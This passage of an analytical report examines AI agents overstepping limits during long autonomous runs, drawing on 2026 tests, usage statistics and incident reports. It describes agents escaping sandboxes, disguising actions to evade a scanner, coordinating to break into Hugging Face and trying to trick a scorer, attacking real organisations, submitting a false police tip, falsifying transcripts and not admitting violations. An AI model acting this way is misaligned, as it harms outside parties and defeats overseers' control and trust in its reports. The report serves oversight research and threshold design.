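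Later work on the July incident suggests that correcting such a belief may not be enough. In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation of how alignment failures had contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers repeatedly edited the agent's summary to make clear that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but Mythos 5 attacked just as often, sometimes after agreeing that the attack would be harmful.

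In a related experiment, Anthropic restarted the agent many times from the same point in the record. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. The 83% applies only to an agent that has already reached that point, which few runs do. But the replays are better evidence of a difference between the models than AISI's original 122 runs, because all the models started from the same point.

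### Why one test score is not enough

OpenAI's own tests rank Astra and Sol the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* says this test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it stays within its assigned scope, a question close to AISI's. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI also found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol.

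Both sets of results could be accurate. AISI focused on one kind of attack and selected scenarios likely to produce it, while OpenAI's coding tasks were closer to everyday work. A company can also train a model on situations similar to those in its own tests, and the model may then behave well in those situations but not in others.

Earlier AISI figures further complicate the comparison. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in a set of AISI's cyber evaluations sometimes tried to cheat by taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action. Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit it. A developer who relies on an agent's own account of its overnight work could therefore miss serious violations.

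Disagreement of this kind is common. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety tests and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. They found a value of 0.10, which is no better than chance. Some disagreement was to be expected because the four tests covered three different risks. An organisation that wants to estimate λ, the rate of serious unsanctioned actions in the earlier formula, needs tests that use its own tools, limits and kinds of task, because it cannot take λ from a model's general safety score.

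### The missing test of duration

These experiments show that missing limits and impossible tasks make unsanctioned actions more likely, but none of them isolates the effect of time. Ying and colleagues removed the limits at a fixed point in fairly short runs. Souly and colleagues used a summary to imitate a long run. They also saw unsanctioned actions in scenarios without a summary, but those scenarios differed in so many other ways that the rates cannot be compared.

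The nearest evidence is about context length. Li and colleagues cite research by Hadeliya and others in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process). This suggests that safety training can become unreliable in long contexts. However, refusing a harmful request is different from remembering an operator's limits, and a long run can have a short context if the harness compacts it often.

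A direct test would assign many copies of an agent the same job and the same limits, and give each copy a chance to take the same forbidden action at a randomly chosen time, such as after one hour, eight hours or a day. If the copies took the action equally often at each time, longer runs would be riskier only because they contain more opportunities. If the rate jumped after compaction, the summaries would be the cause. A steady rise while the limits remained in the context would be the strongest argument for capping how many hours an agent can run.

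Suppose an agent has one opportunity an hour to overstep its limits, and takes it 1% of the time while those limits are in its context. Over an eight-hour night, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. If compaction removes the limits after four hours and the rate then rises to the 62% that Ying and colleagues measured, the chance becomes 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.38⁴, or 98%. Stopping the agent after four hours would reduce this to 3.9% but halve its working time. Keeping the limits in the compaction summary would return the risk to 7.7% for the full eight hours.

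Such a test would be expensive, because each of the longest runs would take an agent a day. The simulation would also have to stay convincing throughout, and Astra already found errors in AISI's simulation in runs of at most 200 turns. An organisation could avoid that problem by using a real but isolated copy of its own systems, with a harmless action standing in for the forbidden one.

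## Usage data on how much autonomy people grant

Experiments can show what an agent does when it has a chance to overstep, but how often it gets that chance depends on how people use it. The most detailed public evidence is Anthropic's February 2026 study, which uses two sets of records. The first is Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish because it runs the product. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. The API sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which calls belong to the same job. Claude labelled both sets because privacy rules prevent staff from reading the conversations.

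### How long agents run

A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of Claude's work on a prompt. In Claude Code, the median turn length was about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returning from holiday switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Growth in users may also explain why the median stayed steady, since new users with small requests add many short turns while established users delegate more.

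Counting turns understates the importance of long ones. If 999 turns last 45 seconds each and one lasts 45 minutes, the long turn is 0.1% of the turns but almost 6% of the running time. If the risk of an unsanctioned action grows with the hours an agent runs, the share of running time is more relevant than the share of turns.

An independent dataset, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), gives similar results. It contains almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. These developers are early adopters who work on public projects, and about 16% of all sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. The dataset also omits sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's work entirely.

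Turn length also doesn't show how many agents a person runs at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured this for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex ran agents for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. Someone watching one agent at a time for sixteen hours a day would see less than a quarter of that work.

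OpenAI's staff have unlimited access and know the product well, so Johnston and colleagues treat them as a preview of what heavy use could look like elsewhere. About two thirds of outside users never ran two agents at once in the week studied. But outside users are also delegating larger jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users gave Codex a task that would take a person over an hour. The share of individual users who requested something that would take more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of the year. These estimates of what people asked for do not show whether Codex succeeded or whether anyone supervised it.

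### Approvals, questions and interruptions

Anthropic's figures on supervision come mainly from Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

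These comparisons cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out must have averaged about five a day. People who use the product that heavily may have worked differently from the start, so the trend could partly reflect who keeps using it.

Claude can also limit its own autonomy by stopping to ask. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic found that it did so more often than people interrupted it. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Another 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

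Baumann and colleagues found the opposite. In their Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The two studies may count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues' example uses a special question tool, so their count may leave out questions at the end of an ordinary reply. Until somebody settles this, developers can't safely assume that the agent will ask for clarification more often than they would interrupt it.

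In the API records, people appeared less involved in harder work. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws.

### Whether experienced users watch more or check less

Anthropic interprets the Claude Code figures as a change in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve actions one by one and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users still monitor the agent actively, and Anthropic relies on this interpretation when it advises against requiring people to approve every action.

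Interruptions are weak evidence of that kind of monitoring. In about a third of cases, people interrupted to provide technical context or a correction, and in 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. They also commonly interrupted because they had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic's list of reasons, which is not exhaustive, does not include stopping an agent that had exceeded its authority. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

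The two averages could rise together even if nobody watched the automatically approved sessions. Suppose every session has the same number of turns, and people never interrupt when automatic approval is on. New users, with 20% of their sessions in this mode, would interrupt 5% of turns overall if they interrupted 6.25% of turns in their other sessions. Experienced users, with 40% in this mode, would interrupt 9% overall if they interrupted 15% of turns in their other sessions. Ruling this out would require the interruption rate for the automatically approved sessions alone.

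A competing explanation is that people check less. Anthropic's August 2026 product announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, provides some support. Users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. The approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

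The same announcement describes a more informative experiment, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If these rates hold for real users, asking for more approvals could make each one less useful.

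Auto mode replaces most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%). The programmer Simon Willison points out that the check still misses 11%.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose company depends on the code. Anthropic also published these results to justify a change to its product. Its records of real sessions are consistent with the test results. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the figures cover only flagged sessions from people who had agreed to share their data, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

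Approvals and interruptions are only part of supervision. Drawing on interviews with developers, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identified four forms of supervision, which *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) lists as control set in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring in real time and review afterwards. People seem to take planning more seriously than individual permissions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, although many of those rejections probably concern software design rather than safety.

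Developers also continue to check results. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. But code from those sessions introduced 0.47 possible security flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code. Differences in the kinds of project could explain part of this gap. Another possible reason is that users notice a broken button more easily than a hidden security flaw.

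Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) adds evidence about who delegates most, based on about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude typically took five actions per prompt from a novice and twelve per prompt from an expert. An expert here is someone who appeared to understand the task at hand, whatever their job or experience with Claude Code.

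It is somewhat reassuring that people who understand a task delegate more per prompt, because they are probably also better at noticing when the agent gets it wrong. But the link between expertise and noticing errors is partly built into the study's method. Claude rated users' expertise partly from what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, so people who visibly checked its work were more likely to count as experts. The study also excludes non-interactive use, where nobody is there to answer the agent's questions. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity.

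Supervision can also tire people. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand. This is only a correlation, but it fits the fall in the testers' performance over a session. In 59% of answers about what would make them grant an agent more autonomy, developers mentioned limits on what it could do, a better view of its actions or a way to undo them.

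Both readings are partly right. Developers check individual actions less carefully as they get used to an agent, but many still pay attention to its plans and results. This kind of oversight suits the online shop's coding agent better than its payment agent, whose mistakes may be impossible to undo by the time someone reviews them. Anthropic accepts that software is unusually easy to supervise this way, and that the shift may be slower or take a different form in other fields.

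The fall from 87% to 67% on the API also fits both readings. It may mean that nobody checks the harder work, or that a person checks once at the end of a long task, so most of its tool calls involve no one. In Anthropic's own validation, Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it found nobody involved. Both percentages are therefore upper bounds on the involvement visible in the records. At least a third of the calls on complex tasks show no sign of a person, although a customer might still review the result in a system that Anthropic cannot observe.

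### What the agents' actions could do

Most actions in the API sample were minor, but about 8,000 tool calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible. About 80% of all calls in the sample came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

Anthropic's sample consists of tool calls, so it gives more weight to agents that take many small steps. Suppose one coding agent edits files 990 times and ten other agents each send a single email. Irreversible actions would make up 1% of the 1,000 calls, but ten of the eleven agents would have taken one. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls in the sample, so an office that uses agents mainly for correspondence should expect irreversible actions to make up much more than 0.8% of its calls.

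Anthropic also had Claude score each call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it seems to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged their scores.

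| Cluster of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing repairs to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking whether a system is working normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |

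Few clusters scored high on both. The backdoors are an exception, but Anthropic thinks many such actions were security tests. It often cannot tell a test from real use, or whether anyone carried out the trades Claude ordered, so real use may be even less risky than the table suggests.

Anthropic's method could hide dangerous uses. It leaves out clusters with too few customers or actions, so if only one company had put an agent in charge of something critical, the data would not show it. Averages also hide variation within a cluster. A cluster in which 13% of actions scored 10 for risk and the rest scored 1 would average 2.2, the same as cryptocurrency trading. The scores come from Claude's general judgement, with no fixed criteria for each level, and Anthropic recommends them only for comparing actions, so a threshold such as "no agent above 6" would have little meaning.

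The mix of work also changed in the later study of Claude Code sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share devoted to operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in operating live software can affect customers immediately.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It bases this partly on the contrast with METR's time horizons. The longest turns also grew smoothly across model releases, which suggests that users' habits and the product were changing as well as the models. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session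 fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Such a gap probably exists, but its size is unclear. A turn may be short because the request was small. If the shop's developer asks the coding agent to explain an error message, the agent may finish in twenty seconds even if she would have let it run all night. Turn length measures how much autonomy agents exercise, and people may already grant them much more, particularly in sessions with automatic approval.

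The overhang also doesn't show that more autonomy would be safe. "Handle" here means completing the work, and neither that ability nor a long time horizon is evidence that an agent will respect its limits. The internal figures have the same weakness because they cover successes and interventions but not unsanctioned actions. Staff may have intervened less because Claude made fewer mistakes, or because they had come to trust it and watched less closely.

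The good record of agents in use also depends partly on the supervision they receive. If users correct an agent after nearly half of their prompts, its results are little evidence of how it would perform without those corrections. People also choose which jobs to leave unattended, and they presumably start with those where a mistake would matter least. An organisation that gave an agent the same freedom over its payment system could not assume that the error rate would stay the same.

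More cautiously, the idea can be used as a warning that autonomy can increase quickly without a new model. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Many users' agents could then act without asking for approval each time, although the automatic check still applied and users could switch back.

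## Incident reports from 2026

Several AI companies published incident reports in 2026, usually about their own agents. These reports describe individual failures, sometimes almost hour by hour. A rare serious failure barely affects usage statistics, because they average over large numbers of mostly harmless actions. The reported incidents differ in how long the agent acted before anyone noticed, what it could reach, how much harm it did and what stopped it.

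### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the company's first, limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. It also often looked for ways around the limits of its sandbox, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user.

In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which tell participants to submit results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. The sandbox should have blocked the submission, and earlier models had given up at this point, but after an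 hour the model found a weakness in the sandbox and published its work.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by a Claude agent that another company was testing. The model had done little harm, but nobody could undo it, so the case would get a low grade for severity and the highest grade for the time needed to reverse the harm.

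Another case shows why approving actions one by one may not be enough. The model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When an automatic scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its actions so that the scanner would not recognise them, and explained this openly in its comments to the user. OpenAI argues that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

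OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It added a monitor that tracks the whole run instead of checking single actions, and can pause the session and alert the user. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done. OpenAI then restored limited access.

OpenAI had also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model stayed within its limits for longer. This is some evidence that λ, the hourly rate of serious unsanctioned actions, can rise during a run, and that training can reduce the rise. But OpenAI gives no rates, and it doesn't explain whether the models lost the instructions through compaction, which a better summary could fix, or ignored instructions still in their context.

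To test the new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out before it took effect. The same command could have taken the website offline if the model had run it on the online shop's live server, so the low rating was partly due to luck and to where the model was working.

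OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. The same day, its investigators found evidence that agents in its cybersecurity evaluations, which ran without the company's usual protections, had broken into Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and that about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared service that supplied them with software. They used it as a message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up work that none of them could have done alone. About 700 agents joined the attack.

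OpenAI's technical report, published the same day in August, describes agents looking for the test's solutions online. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) had the impression that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious.

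Agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, obtained passwords for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI's report shows that the warning signs began two months earlier:

- *8 to 26 May.* Agents in training runs try to reach the internet, leave notes for one another and eventually succeed. An OpenAI team notices some of this activity.
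- *27 June.* A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advises that the run doesn't have to stop.
- *4 to 7 July.* The agents' activity brings down the shared service. OpenAI discovers that agents had taken administrator control of it, closes the weaknesses it knows about and resumes its cyber evaluations.
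- *8 July.* Agents in new runs reach the internet again.
- *11 to 13 July.* Agents break into Hugging Face.
- *16 and 17 July.* Hugging Face announces a security incident. OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to find out whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data.
- *19 and 20 July.* An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It stops the evaluation and tells Hugging Face.

OpenAI began containing the agents 12 days after they first accessed the internet and a week after the break-in had ended. METR found that the activity wound down when many agents' runs ended on 12 July, but it doesn't know why so many ended then. Under the definition of loss of control best suited to thresholds, OpenAI had lost control, because nobody there was in a position to intervene before the harm occurred.

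The alert that finally worked also depended partly on chance, because other agents had attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company says those attacks did not contribute to the break-in. Without them, OpenAI might have had to wait to hear from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server among the traces.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The most instructive warning was an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. It had an indicator and a level but no fixed response, so the staff on duty had to decide what to do. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant.

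The report also contains unusually direct evidence about duration. OpenAI gave its agents different reasoning budgets, and those allowed to work longer were more likely to join the message board. Because the company set the budgets, hard tasks taking longer can't fully explain the pattern. However, the same pattern would appear if the risk per hour (λ) were constant, so the finding doesn't show that the tenth hour is more dangerous than the first.

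Obstacles may have mattered more than how long the agents ran. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one the models had solved before. This pattern matches the experiments in which agents broke visible rules when they had no permitted way to finish.

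### Claude's break-ins during security tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. In August the company found a seventh case, from January. In all seven, Claude's task was to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access. It did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests, and nobody had told it which systems it could attack.

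The seven runs make up four incidents:

- *Claude Opus 4.7* attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs. It copied passwords and user data, and deleted records.
- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
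- *An internal research model* scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the company was real and stopped.
- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Nobody at Anthropic noticed at the time, so no person stopped them. The Python library's security system removed the malicious package. The research model stopped itself, but when Anthropic later restarted it from points in the record, it usually continued the attack. The company thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

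The oldest incidents in the July report dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next day, from evidence that had been in its logs for months. None of the affected organisations had warned Anthropic, and the first two it reached had not detected anything. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training.

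The first search, however, relied on an AI agent to go through the transcripts and missed the set that contained the January incident. Anthropic came across that set only while gathering material for METR, which is conducting an independent investigation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it attacked was simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September. It now thinks Claude was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and was reckless in pursuing its task. The company says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements about them.

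That bias can also defeat oversight. Anthropic tested whether its newer safeguards would have caught the three incidents in its July report. Monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour, and the automatic check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident because it judged from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. In the terms of Barrett and colleagues' analysis, the overseer received incorrect feedback.

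### Real forms, paid data and Indian business records

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed several less serious cases, which are described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In one, when a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and ran its calculations there instead. In another, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Anthropic sees most of this behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

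In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it came to a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip claiming to remember "someone matching the description", although the page described no suspect. Anthropic thinks Claude was making up sample content and did not intend to deceive anyone. Claude's instructions ruled out steps such as logging in but did not prohibit submitting forms.

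The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and informed the police ten days after that, once it had completed technical checks, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. Anthropic says the cases it disclosed that day had minimal real-world impact. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the police as calling the delay "unacceptable". Both assessments can be right, because the spam filter, rather than Anthropic's monitoring, limited the harm.

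In response, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that the company tested new blocking tools on the reported cases and the tools stopped all of them. Like OpenAI's replay of its long-running model's misbehaviour, this tested only known failures, and future failures may be different.

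A week later, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued an advisory about similar events. Aryan, in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, quotes the agency as saying that agents had reached the live systems of several Indian organisations "during research and evaluation activity". The agents read business records, including personal and confidential data, using credentials that the organisations had left exposed. None of the organisations noticed. The AI companies found the activity in their own reviews and reported it voluntarily.

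Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* notes that CERT-In did not name the companies, models or organisations involved, or say how many organisations and records were involved. Some of the cases could therefore be ones that AI companies have described elsewhere. Indian organisations must report a cyber incident within six hours of noticing it, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*, so the deadline does not start if they don't notice the incident.

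NDTV also lists a breach of an Australian government system among the best-known cases of agents escaping their test environments.

The CERT-In advisory separately describes criminals who used AI tools to attack Indian companies. These attacks are misuse rather than a loss of control, but they indicate how much time defenders have. The time between the attackers' first access and the final damage fell from several days to a few hours, so an organisation that needed even one day to respond, let alone 12, would be far too late.

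### Which limit would have helped

"Unknown" in the table means that the reports described here do not give the information.

| Incident | Duration | Scope | Consequences | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model publishes its work | One hour to get past the sandbox; whole run unknown | A public GitHub project | Competitors reuse the method; little harm, but irreversible | Unknown |
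| Hugging Face intrusion | Five days, 8 to 13 July, across many runs | The internet, Hugging Face's live systems and OpenAI's own | Agents take passwords, private data and code | 11 days from first internet access to the alert |
| Claude's four break-ins | 10 to 34 hours per run | The internet and several organisations' systems | Agents take data, delete records and spread a malicious package | Three to four months for the oldest case in the July report; at least six for the January one |
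| False police tip | Unknown | Live web forms | The police receive a false tip, which their filter stops | 72 days |
| Other cases of 9 October | Unknown | A university server, government forms and paid data | Minimal, according to Anthropic | Unknown |
| Indian organisations | Unknown | Live systems of several organisations | Agents read personal and confidential records | Unknown |

An effective limit on scope would have prevented every incident in the table, since each involved an agent using a live system in a way it had no authority to. In most cases, the developers thought they already had such a limit. OpenAI's agents broke through the one OpenAI had set, and Anthropic had not checked that its own existed. A threshold for scope therefore has to require developers to test that the limit works, and to test it again whenever someone changes the environment.

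Some of the October cases need a finer limit, because the agents were supposed to use real websites. The harness could have let them read pages but not submit forms, which would have stopped the police tip without preventing most other work.

A time limit would have helped much less consistently. OpenAI's long-running model took an hour to find a way out, so a 45-minute limit might have stopped it, but would also have defeated the purpose of a model built to work for days. In Anthropic's security tests, a check every eight hours would have given a reviewer at least one chance to intervene in each run and four in the longest. No practical time limit would have stopped the false tip, which took a single submission.

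The Hugging Face intrusion shows another weakness of time limits. The agents left messages, passwords and tools for one another, so the project could continue after a run ended. On 19 July, agents in a separate run used material left over from the earlier attack to regain administrator access. If OpenAI had stopped every agent after eight hours but kept the shared service running, new agents could have continued the work, so a limit on duration also has to cover what agents leave behind.

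A limit based on consequences could require a person's approval before an agent publishes something, submits a form or uses a credential that nobody gave it. Such a rule would apply to almost every incident in the table. However, the harness can hold an action for approval only if the action passes through it. An agent that escapes its sandbox may take a route the harness doesn't control, so approvals also depend on a secure sandbox.

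The earliest warning might have come from an alarm that triggers when an agent first tries to use a password from outside its task, like the one in the invented thresholds for the shop's coding agent. On 13 May, 59 days before the break-in, an agent in an OpenAI training run used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential. That run had no direct connection with the later attack, but an investigation might have led OpenAI to fix the environment and the training that rewarded such behaviour. The alarm would not have helped if staff had responded as they did on 27 June.

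Detection can be much faster than it appears from the table. OpenAI's new monitoring detected the September case in 15 minutes, although AISI's monitoring took more than two days during its 122 runs.

### Gaps in the record

Incident reports are weak evidence of how often agents overstep, because they rarely count the runs in which nothing happened. METR's "tens of thousands" of agents could mean 20,000 or 90,000, so the 700 that joined the attack could be between 0.8% and 3.5% of the total. The 700 also influenced one another, and a single successful message board accounts for nearly all of them.

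Anthropic's first review does give a total, and six of the 141,006 runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500. But the total covers every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, presumably including many in which it could solve the task without looking any further. The share of runs that went wrong when the internet was open and Claude was stuck would be more useful. The July report doesn't provide that rate, which could be far higher.

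The detection times are more informative, although they are probably too short because they exclude incidents that nobody has discovered. Most of the affected organisations whose response is known did not notice the intruders, so there may well be other organisations that have not noticed theirs.

Nearly all the evidence also comes from the companies whose agents misbehaved. They decide what to search, what to publish and how to describe it. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove confidential information from METR's report. METR took no payment and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report mentions. But METR had only six days on site, left much of the reading to AI agents that it says are often unreliable, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. It also admits that a wish not to discourage other companies from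 inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

OpenAI says it observed agents trying to falsify records of their actions, but that none of these attempts affected the logs its monitors use. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The two statements may concern different records, but outside readers can't check, which is why access matters. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

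Most of the agents were taking security tests with their usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* stresses that the company switched them off deliberately, to measure what the models could do. In preliminary experiments at OpenAI, the instructions and harness from its public coding product cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure by more than 99%. A customer's agent is therefore much less likely to behave like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

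The incidents are still relevant to ordinary work. Some of the October cases occurred while Anthropic's staff were using Claude themselves. In one, Mythos 5 got data from a state agency without paying the fee. Nobody had asked the model to attack anything. It had an ordinary research task and met an obstacle, which might also happen to the shop's coding agent on any night.

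## Thresholds in company policies, laws and international guidance

Companies and governments have mostly set thresholds for catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that takes over its own development. Few written rules for advanced AI were designed for a case like that of Mythos 5 and the state agency's data. The catastrophe thresholds still affect ordinary agents, because they determine which safeguards a developer must have ready before letting a new model work alone.

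### What OpenAI tracks

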